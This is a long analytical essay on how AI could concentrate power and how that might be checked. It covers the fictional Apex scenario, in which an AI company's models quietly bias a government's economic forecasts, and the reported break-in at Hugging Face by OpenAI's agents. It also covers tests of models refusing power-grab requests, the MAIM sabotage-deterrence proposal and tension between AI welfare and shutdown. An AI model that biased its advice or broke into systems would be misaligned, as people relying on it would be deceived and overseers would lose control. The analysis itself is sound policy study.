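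### Firms that governments cannot afford to confront

Governments check companies by taxing them, regulating them and sometimes breaking them up. These checks work as long as a government doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. 80,000 Hours describes how governments could become dependent if AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes while its ministries ran on their models. Any official who wanted to regulate the companies would put the government's budget at risk, and might have to rely on the companies' own models to predict the effects of regulation.

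The article illustrates this with a fictional company called Apex. By 2032, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue, and the government has put AI development under a council that relies on Apex's systems. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's economic models predict a collapse if he goes ahead. The proposal is quietly dropped, and the models' bias towards Apex is too subtle for anyone else to detect.

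No real company is close to this size. According to 80,000 Hours, none earns as much as 1% of world GDP. If one reached 1% and then doubled every year while the rest of the economy grew by 3% a year, it would produce more than everyone else combined after about seven years. If the company grew by 30% a year, this would take about 20 years. Either pace would be very hard to keep up. The company would need land, electricity and chips from other people, who would charge more as it grew, and its customers would also get richer by using its products.

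Forethought's point about armed force also applies here, because a government could seize a company that defied it. But the company could prevent this without winning a fight if it made a confrontation so damaging that each government left the problem to the next one. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies at once, so for now governments still have some power to check them.

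### People whose cooperation nobody needs

Kulveit and colleagues argue that most people could lose their power without anyone seizing it. They think economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The more important reason, in their view, is that economies and states cannot function without people's work. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them too far.

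AI could weaken this dependence gradually, through decisions that are each reasonable. A company replaces workers because its competitors have done so, and more income goes to the owners of AI. The state then collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages. It automates its offices and its army to save money or keep up with other states. Eventually, a strike costs employers little, a tax revolt costs the state little, and few soldiers remain who could refuse an order.

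These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Even a sensible remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on a state that no longer needs them, even though they keep their purchasing power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. Hadshar described a similar future in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue, the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, and a handful of people settle foreign policy and investment among themselves. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

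There is little direct evidence of how a state would treat citizens it didn't need, since no state has ever managed without its people. Workers have received around 60% of US GDP for over a century. The paper's closest comparison is with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. They need less from their citizens, so they can more easily ignore them. Norway is only a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which shows that good institutions can survive great wealth. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't show that those institutions would survive if the state didn't need its citizens. Similarly, pensioners have plenty of political influence without working, but they live among workers who expect to be pensioners one day.

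Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this leave out organised resistance. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so they depict society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have often fought over new technologies and changed how others used them. The alliance of unions, faith groups and conservatives behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration suggests that something similar is beginning with AI.

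Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect competition between companies and between states to gradually weaken it. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that human disempowerment is inevitable. Whether resistance succeeds probably depends on when it comes, because people can use strikes and taxes as leverage only while somebody needs their work and money.

### Why obedient AGI could make this worse

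Most work on preventing loss of control tries to make AI do what its operators intend. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that success would create a danger of its own. His argument has five steps:

1. AGI would give very great power to whoever directs it.
2. Developers are trying to make AGI "intent-aligned", so that it always tries to do what its operators want.
3. An intent-aligned AGI would not resist an operator who abused it, so resistance would have to come from people with far less power.
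4. Sooner or later an operator would abuse it, because power had corrupted the original operators or because worse people had replaced them.
5. The abuse could last indefinitely, because AGI could help the operator to eliminate every rival.

The first step works only if a few people direct AGI. If everyone had an equally capable and obedient system, obedience would spread power around. Mueller would also object that intelligence is not the same as power, but Friederich has in mind systems that make scientific and military breakthroughs, which would bring a good deal of power.

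The second step is roughly right about the companies that train AI. Their products already refuse some customers' requests, but a company that can train a model to refuse can also train it to stop. This makes the third step hard to dispute. Laws might restrict how a president could use AGI, but an AGI that served only him would still help him if he broke them.

The fourth step depends on whether the annual risk of serious abuse stays constant. At 2% a year, the chance of serious abuse over a century is about 87%. If the risk starts at 2% but halves each year as institutions adapt, the total chance stays below 4%. Friederich thinks serious abuse would almost certainly happen eventually, but he needs a reason to expect institutions not to improve.

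An obvious objection to the fifth step is that several operators could keep one another in check. Friederich doubts this would be stable. States can deter nuclear attacks partly because everyone can tell when someone has used a nuclear weapon, whereas an attack with AGI might be hidden and deniable. This worry is reasonable, though states have lived with hidden cyberattacks for years and none has achieved world domination.

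If the argument is right, the two dangers also differ in how long they last. The risk from AGI that ignores its operators should mostly end once researchers know how to make it obey, but the risk from obedient AGI lasts as long as such AGI exists.

Friederich proposes AGI that belongs to no one in particular. Like a university or constitutional court, it would work for human welfare, follow its own norms and resist anyone who tried to take it over. But an AGI that prevents a dictator from changing its goals may also prevent engineers from correcting them. The proposal therefore gives up some of the control that other people working on AI safety want to secure. It also gives great influence to whoever initially chooses the norms.

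### How concentrated AI is now

Whether few people will direct AGI, as Friederich assumes, depends partly on who controls the materials for building it. The available figures cover several stages between making a chip and selling a model's services.

| What is measured | Largest shares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI chips by value, early 2026 | Nvidia, 83% | Stead and Hobbs |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan, around 90% | Stead and Hobbs |
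| Ownership of AI computing power, late 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | Epoch AI |
| Use of AI computing power, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 10–15% | Epoch AI |
| Business use of language models through programming interfaces, 2025 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 88% together | Chin and colleagues |

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024, although Epoch AI's data do not cover every chip. Owning chips is also different from using them to build leading models. Epoch notes that Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other businesses and its cloud customers. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch thinks they may capture a much larger share within a few years.

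The figure for business use comes second-hand from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so it deserves some caution. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which compared how 24 models respond to requests about power, contains a more recent sign of concentration. Over a 30-day period, one OpenAI model received 40% of the requests sent to those 24 models on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among many models.

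These figures show where companies and states could apply pressure. A company that supplies most of a government's AI could threaten to withdraw it, and a state that controls chip exports can hold back a rival's AI project. But the figures don't measure political power. Nvidia's share of the chip market gives it no authority over a court, and Taiwan's government could regulate TSMC at any time. Concentration is also a risk even if nobody seeks power, because a fault at one of three suppliers could disrupt thousands of businesses at once.

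Better evidence would show how hard it is to refuse or replace the people in charge. An auditor could ask how long a ministry would take to change its AI supplier, or how many people would have to cooperate before an army's AI systems attacked a parliament. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. If those numbers rose while wages fell as a share of income, that would be a much clearer warning than Nvidia's sales.

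### What could keep power in check

One proposal is for developers to publish their models' weights, so that no company could withdraw a model or keep its abilities to itself. This would mainly help against exclusive access. It would also make misuse easier, and it would not give people the computing power to run the model on a large scale. A town council with one copy would be in a poor position against a company that can run a million copies and have them work together. As a compromise, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best abilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

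Governments could also divide control of the most powerful project. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain votes by creating digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, after which the members would have to negotiate a new one. Forethought would exclude authoritarian states, partly because of a survey on support for authoritarian rule. Across 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

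A coalition large enough to include the whole chip industry would have no strong rival outside it. Members could check one another, but if they colluded or one of them captured the project, nobody outside the coalition could threaten its supplies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours such a project but names concentration of power as one of its main drawbacks compared with well-regulated private development.

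A third idea is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore the check that reluctant soldiers provide. Current models sometimes refuse to help people take power. In Martorell and colleagues' tests, models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to do both. For requests to do both, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the loser was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. There was no such rise for control requests, which shifted nobody's power but touched on other sensitive matters.

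These refusals fall far short of a safeguard. Models accepted most requests to take power from a society, and they refused the control requests almost as often as power grabs in general. Within each type of request, the user's existing power made no detectable difference. The requests did not specify how the user would gain power, and many had lawful aims, so they don't directly test whether a model would obey an unlawful order. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They sent each request only once, whereas a real plotter could keep trying or split the plan into harmless-looking pieces.

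The main objection to relying on refusals is that whoever trains the model can remove them. If an army's AI refused to attack a parliament, its commander could order a new version that would obey. Refusal therefore works as a check only if outsiders can inspect the training and test the model for secret loyalties, and if the commander can't dismiss these inspectors.

Aguirre's limits on AGI would prevent the first AGI project from outgrowing everyone else, because nobody could legally build the system it needs. They would do less to prevent a coup, because surveillance software and armed drones can help a small group hold a capital city without matching people at most intellectual tasks. A government could fully comply with a ban on AGI and still build an automated army that would not refuse orders.

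### Whether competition is enough

A more optimistic view is that AI is already spreading power and will keep doing so. 80,000 Hours, which worries that AI could concentrate power, also gives reasons why it might not. AI might never improve itself fast enough to give one developer a large lead. Cheaper methods could let more companies reach the frontier, and competition would then give ordinary people better models, which might narrow the gap in ability between them and the powerful. Voters, the press and others who have power now would also fight to keep it.

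Some evidence supports this. Martorell and colleagues studied 24 models from 16 developers, seven American and nine Chinese, and the two countries' models had similar average scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. A customer who dislikes one company therefore has many alternatives, at least for now. However, the comparison doesn't show how close the best models are, because the researchers chose the models to balance the countries and needed ones that could run with reasoning switched off.

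Competition works best at preventing one project from outgrowing its rivals or a government from becoming dependent on one company, since both dangers arise from the lack of a good substitute. It offers less protection against a coup, because a president who commands an obedient army is no easier to remove when several companies compete to supply it.

Competition may worsen gradual disempowerment. Companies and states replace people with AI because they fear falling behind others that have already done so. A hundred rival employers could automate a country's work as thoroughly as a monopoly could, and each would have more reason than a monopoly to keep automating.

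## Peace between states, shared benefits and an open future

Competition between states is more dangerous than competition between companies in that a state that expects to lose can use force. AI could cause a war this way even if neither side wants one.

### Why a state might strike first

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained how two rational states can go to war because one of them cannot commit to how it will act later. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each now gets 50. A war would leave each with 40 on average, after losses of 10, so both prefer peace. Then B comes close to building a superintelligence that would let it push A's share down to 5. B may sincerely promise not to, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had the system. A can fight now and expect 40, or wait and risk ending up with 5. If the new system could only reduce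 A's share to 45, A would wait. The danger therefore comes from shifts in power that are larger than the losses from a war and too fast for anyone to negotiate guarantees.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence could cause such a shift by speeding up all military innovation. For example, AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear state relies on to retaliate. B might also lose control of its system, which would endanger A too, so A has a reason to stop B whether B succeeds or fails.

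Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. These cases show that the temptation to strike first is real, but that governments can resist it when the stakes are very high.

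### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could prevent a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If every state expects its rivals to disable any project that aims at dominance, no state has much to gain from starting one. They believe this is already the default, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.

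A state would escalate its attacks in stages, beginning with espionage and then secretly corrupting a rival's training data or making its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack data centres or power plants, first with software and then with weapons. As a last step, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

To stop a small attack from growing into a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain this escalation ladder to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. AI systems might eventually inspect sites and report only whether each one complies with agreed limits, without revealing its secrets.

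The scheme has the advantage that rivals don't need to trust each other. It would also slow both sides down, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that it could prevent a race. But the paper warns that sabotage could escalate into military conflict and would probably only delay advanced AI. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, the scheme would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would make it much less stable.

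The scheme also depends on states knowing when to act. Under nuclear deterrence, states retaliate after a weapon is used, but MAIM requires them to attack research before it succeeds, so their spies have to distinguish a project that is about to take off from one that is only improving fast. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was progressing. The scheme fails if spies miss a dangerous project, and a false alarm may start a needless conflict.

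Secrecy makes this worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which would help saboteurs hide their work. But an attack that nobody notices does not deter anyone, and a state that fears secret sabotage may blame its rival for an ordinary fault or mistake a runaway AI for a foreign attack. No government ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that no government had ordered it.

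MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened states might do than as a plan for peace. Its advice on inspections and where to put data centres is useful either way, but the scheme relies on a judgement that nobody can yet make reliably.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to work on the problem of mistaken attacks. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchange candid and constructive. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

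Such a channel could help after an incident like the one in July, because the American government could tell Beijing what had happened before Beijing drew its own conclusions. But 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two sides still have to settle which events they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Each side also has to answer when the other calls, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

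On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is much broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.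 The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military operations.

Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They would have to define a "major" operation and decide how much a person must do. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.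 This risk is plausible, but nobody has studied it well enough to estimate its size.

It is not yet clear whether the November exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, and three days before then Gilad Abiri (2026) was still discussing in Caixin what it should cover. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen was a separate event. The two countries have let AI talks lapse before, as they held one round in Geneva in May 2024 and never held a second.

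The rivalry has continued. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Bessent thinks an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But pursuing that lead may be risky under Fearon's argument, because the larger the lead China expects the United States to gain, the more reason China has to act before it is too late.

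Almost everyone values peace for its own sake, because wars kill people. Peace also helps with other objectives, such as keeping control of AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in a tense rivalry would accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton would not accept more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. But peace is not enough. If one state surrendered as soon as its rival built superintelligence, there would be no war, but the rival would have power that nobody could check.

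### Access, profits and a say

State A would have less to fear if it could count on a share of what State B gained. "Sharing benefits" can mean access to AI, a share of the profits from it, or a say in how people use it. A farmer in Malawi with a free AI adviser on her phone has access, but she gets none of the profits and has no say if the company withdraws the service. If her government received a yearly payment from the company instead, it could build clinics but would have no more influence over the technology than before.

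The United Nations has concentrated on access to AI. In 2024 its advisory body on AI reported that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It proposed a network of centres to train officials and researchers, and a global fund to pay for computing power, data and expertise. In the same year, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 states, on building AI capacity in poorer countries. Secretary-General António Guterres has since suggested a fund of up to about $3 billion.

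That is less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world. It could pay for shared computers and for people who can test a foreign model or adapt it to local languages. This would be valuable because a health ministry that can't judge an AI system has to trust the seller. But countries would still depend on suppliers abroad. Wider access also conflicts with American limits on who can buy or rent advanced chips, at least for countries that Washington sees as rivals.

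### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise now to give away part of any future profits too large to explain without a transformative breakthrough. The percentage it gives away would rise as its profits grew as a share of world output.

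Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and a company makes a $3 trillion profit. Its clause requires it to pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the part between 1% and 10%.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| Next $2 trillion | 20% | $400 billion |
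| Total: $3 trillion | 13.6% on average | $409 billion |

This would come to about $50 each if divided among everyone alive. If it went only to the 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get over $500, or roughly half a year's income at that level.

Such a promise is cheap if a company makes it early. If the company thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance of making that profit, the expected cost of a year's payment is $409 million. Once it has a one in two chance, the expected cost is over $200 billion, and its shareholders will be much less willing to make the promise.

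Companies may also want to undo an earlier promise. OpenAI used to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the rest was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. The nonprofit may benefit from this change, but the case shows that a company can renegotiate its limits as large profits become more likely. A Windfall Clause would therefore need to be a contract that outsiders could enforce. Even then, a company could keep its profits below the threshold by reinvesting them or shifting them to a partner that hadn't signed.

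Governments can enforce taxes more easily, but they usually spend the money at home. The Malawian farmer would gain nothing from an American tax on an American company unless Congress chose to send some of the revenue abroad. Neither a tax nor a clause would give her a say. If the company picked the recipients of its $409 billion, sharing profits could even increase its power.

Most of these benefits are means to things that people want for their own sake, such as health and security. Fairness is an exception. If AI made everyone rich but made a few shareholders a million times richer than anyone else, some people would see nothing left to fix, while others would still object. Sharing can also promote peace if rivals can believe the promise to share.

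### What delay costs

People who die before AI's benefits arrive get no share of them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching superintelligence would kill everybody with probability x, average remaining life after a launch would be (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%.

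That figure depends on the extra 1,360 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The calculation also counts a year in the distant future as equal to a year now. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and the limit falls when he allows for such caution.

Most importantly, the simple model compares launching now with never launching, but the real choice is usually between now and later. In Bostrom's other models, safety research reduces the risk over time. In these models, it is best to launch quickly if the risk is already low and to wait if it is high, though seldom for more than a few years. The wait is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. In many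 versions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, since researchers could learn most by studying the finished system. It is better still to let the length of the pause depend on safety tests.

These models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They assume that each person has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. But most deaths come in old age, and only about 0.8% of the population dies each year (62 million people, at 170,000 a day). Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% now and would be 18% in a year. Launching now gives people an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. With a yearly death rate of 2.5%, waiting a year gives them 97.5% × 82%, or just under 80%, so launching now is slightly better. With a rate of 0.8%, waiting gives them about 81%, so waiting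 is better. The assumption matters less for long delays, because the death rate of people alive today rises as they age.

The main reply to Bostrom is that catastrophe, unlike delay, is irreversible. If a cure comes a year late, millions of people die, but others live to benefit from it, whereas extinction would leave nobody to benefit. Even if we count only people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, more than die in a year. If we also count 100 billion people who might live later, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points.

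Bostrom openly leaves these future people out. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The paper also cites his 2003 work, which shows that very long delays can be best for humanity's whole future if they make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

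Whose interests count also affects who should decide. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept more. A company head in his sixties who cares little about later generations would therefore launch sooner than most of the people he puts at risk would want. The old and the sick have good reason to side with him, because they are less able to wait than the young.

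Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt their armed forces, so that the work moved into secret military projects. Or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in one sudden jump when it ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that haste is safer. The deaths are a real harm of any delay, so anyone who proposes slowing down should say how much risk they expect it to remove. If Aguirre is right that weaker AI tools could deliver most of the cures, a delay would cause fewer of these deaths.

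### Lock-in

People can also survive a mistake but be unable to reverse it. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. As a mild example, the US Constitution gives each state two senators and forbids taking away a state's equal vote without its consent. In 1790, the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. California now has more than 60 times as many as Wyoming, but Wyoming can still refuse to give up its equal vote.

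Nearly every political arrangement so far has eventually weakened, because dictators die, their successors want different things, and officials lose interest in the original cause. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. A regime could store a detailed record of its values in many places and have AI systems apply them. The systems would not age, and they could compare copies of the record to find errors. If no outside power was strong enough to interfere, the regime might last for millions of years. The argument assumes that AI systems can be made to hold their goals reliably, which nobody can do yet. Progress in controlling AI would therefore make this kind of lock-in more plausible.

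### Is survival enough?

Forethought's series *Better Futures* (2025), written mainly by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that people who care about the long term have thought too much about whether humanity survives and too little about how well things go if it does. The value of the future depends on both. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be 10% as good as the best one we could achieve. The expected value is 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%.

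The conclusion depends on the 10%. Unlike many people, MacAskill doubts that a rich, free and peaceful world would be nearly as good as possible, because a future could go well in most respects and still lose most of its value through a single moral mistake. Societies that kept slaves often thought themselves decent, and people today may be just as blind about how they treat animals or will treat digital minds. He thinks the value of the future may be the product of several factors. If there were five and humanity got each of them 60% right, the product would be only 8%. If the factors were averaged instead, the result would be 60%, and survival would again look like the more urgent problem.

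No experiment could show which rule is correct, because the answer depends on what makes a future good. Someone who thinks a billion happy lives are about as good as a trillion has less reason to worry about missed potential than someone who thinks a trillion are a thousand times better.

A more practical doubt is whether anyone today can shape the future so far ahead, since most attempts fade. If a reform has a 90% chance of surviving each century, it has a 35% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a one in 30,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Forethought reasonably answers that AGI may soon make some arrangements permanent, so decisions made now could matter for much longer than past ones. But the surest way to secure a good future would be to lock it in, and that would also lock in any mistakes that the generation doing so couldn't see.

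Keeping the future open takes much less foresight than choosing the best future, because it doesn't require anyone to know what people will value in 10,000 years. A legislature can ask whether its successors will be able to repeal a law. States can put an expiry date on an agreement about who controls AGI or who owns resources in space, though either measure could still fail.

Some arrangements have to be hard to change, however. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This limits current voters so that later voters still have a choice. A promise to a rival state also has to be hard to break, or it won't give the rival a reason to hold back. AGI governance should therefore aim to preserve the ability to correct mistakes, and it can entrench a few rules that protect that ability.

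Most people value an open future mainly because it lets later generations correct this one's mistakes. Anyone who would refuse to lock in even the best possible arrangement also values it for its own sake.

### The possible interests of AI systems

Later generations might also need to correct mistakes in how people treat AI systems. Protecting these systems belongs on the list of objectives if some of them can suffer, because their treatment would then matter for its own sake. Otherwise it belongs there only as a precaution, if at all.

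Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that, in the near future, some AI systems will be conscious or have interests of their own for other reasons. They did not claim that this was true of any existing system. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

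Assessing whether an AI system has feelings is very difficult. A person who says she is in pain usually is, but a language model has learned from billions of human sentences about pain and could produce the same words without feeling anything. Developers can also train it to deny having feelings. Researchers can look for internal features that are important according to theories of consciousness, but those features differ from theory to theory.

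Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI argued in 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people will become attached to them and demand rights for them. His concern is well founded, since users already form strong attachments to chatbots. But his argument is about appearances, and a system could seem conscious and feel nothing, or suffer without showing it. In the second case, a rule about appearances would only hide the suffering.

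Because AI systems could be copied in huge numbers, a mistake in either direction about whether they can suffer would be serious. If a company ran a billion copies of a system that could suffer, ignoring their suffering might cause more harm than most wars. If the systems felt nothing, protecting them would take resources from people who do feel. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a country that banned the mistreatment of digital workers could lose business to countries that allowed it, so the protections might erode unless states agreed on them.

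Protecting the welfare of AI systems can also conflict with controlling them. A right not to be switched off would prevent people from stopping a dangerous system. But people can stop a system without destroying it. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which would allow someone to run them again. It has also let some models end abusive conversations. Neither measure stops engineers from correcting a model, and little would be lost if the models turn out to feel nothing.

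Granting AI systems legal rights would be a much bigger step. If they could own property or vote, they might gain enough money and influence to keep those rights even if people later concluded that they had no interests to protect. This risk is a good reason to start with reversible measures, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because an industry that depended on billions of unprotected digital workers would also be very hard to change.

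## Importance, urgency and conflicts between objectives

A minister who says that keeping control of AI "comes first" could mean that it matters more than the other objectives, that work on it should start soonest, or that it should win whenever two objectives conflict. She could be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

The importance of an objective is how much expected loss people avoid, or how much good they gain, by meeting it. Its urgency is how much of that value they lose by starting later. Tractability is how far a given amount of effort advances the objective, and neglectedness is how little effort others are putting into it.

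### How effective altruists compare problems

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, so they often have to compare problems as different as malaria and nuclear war. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes a method that came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. It breaks down the value of extra effort into three ratios:

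- Scale is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem.
- Solvability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar or worker provides.

When someone multiplies the three together, the middle terms cancel out and leave the good that one more dollar or worker does.

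80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times as much, which lets people add scores instead of multiplying. Suppose meeting an objective would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, which scores 14 for scale. A thousand people work on it, which scores 6 for neglectedness, and doubling their number would solve 1% of the problem, which scores 4 for solvability, for a total of 24. One more worker would increase the staff by 0.1% and solve about 0.001% of the problem, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800 lives on average.

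How an objective ranks depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. In the same way, "preventing AI-assisted coups" might rank above "avoiding concentration of power", even though achieving the second would also achieve the first. A fair comparison needs objectives of roughly similar breadth.

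It is also easy to count neglectedness twice. If tractability means what another $1 million would achieve, it already reflects how much other people spend, because extra money usually achieves less in a crowded field. Neglectedness is a separate factor only if tractability means what a given percentage increase in resources would achieve, which is how 80,000 Hours defines "solvability". Neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for it, and they may have left a problem alone because nobody can solve it.

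Neglectedness is a more useful criterion for individuals than for governments. A researcher choosing a career has to take other people's choices as given, but a government with a large budget partly decides which objectives are neglected. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill applies the same factors to the choice between helping humanity survive and helping it flourish. He thinks flourishing is more neglected, partly because nearly everyone has a selfish reason to want to survive.

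### When the less important objective should come first

Suppose a ministry has enough staff to meet only one objective each year. Objective A is worth 100 if met now and 95 if met in a year. Objective B is worth 40 if met now and 10 if met in a year. Starting with A yields a total of 100 + 10 = 110, while starting with B yields 40 + 95 = 135. Starting with B is better, even though A is far more important, because a year's delay reduces A's value by only 5 but B's by 30.

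The ministry should compare the amount it would lose by delay rather than the proportion. If B were worth only 4 now and 1 in a year, delay would still destroy three-quarters of its value, but starting with A would yield a total of 101 and starting with B only 99.

The example also assumes that the ministry will get a second year. If an election or a crisis might end its work before then, the ministry should start with B only when the chance of a second year is above about 71%. Below that, it should take the 100 first. People who expect a catastrophe soon therefore have a reason to start with the most important objective, even if another one is more urgent.

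80,000 Hours has no general way to account for work that other people will do in the future. One answer, in the forum discussion *How to factor urgency when comparing problems*, is to treat urgency as a kind of neglectedness. If a problem can wait, others will probably get to it eventually, but if it is urgent, too few people may work on it in time. This is useful for choosing a career, but it leaves out part of what urgency means for a government, because some objectives get harder to meet with every year of delay, however many people work on them later.

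### What makes an objective urgent

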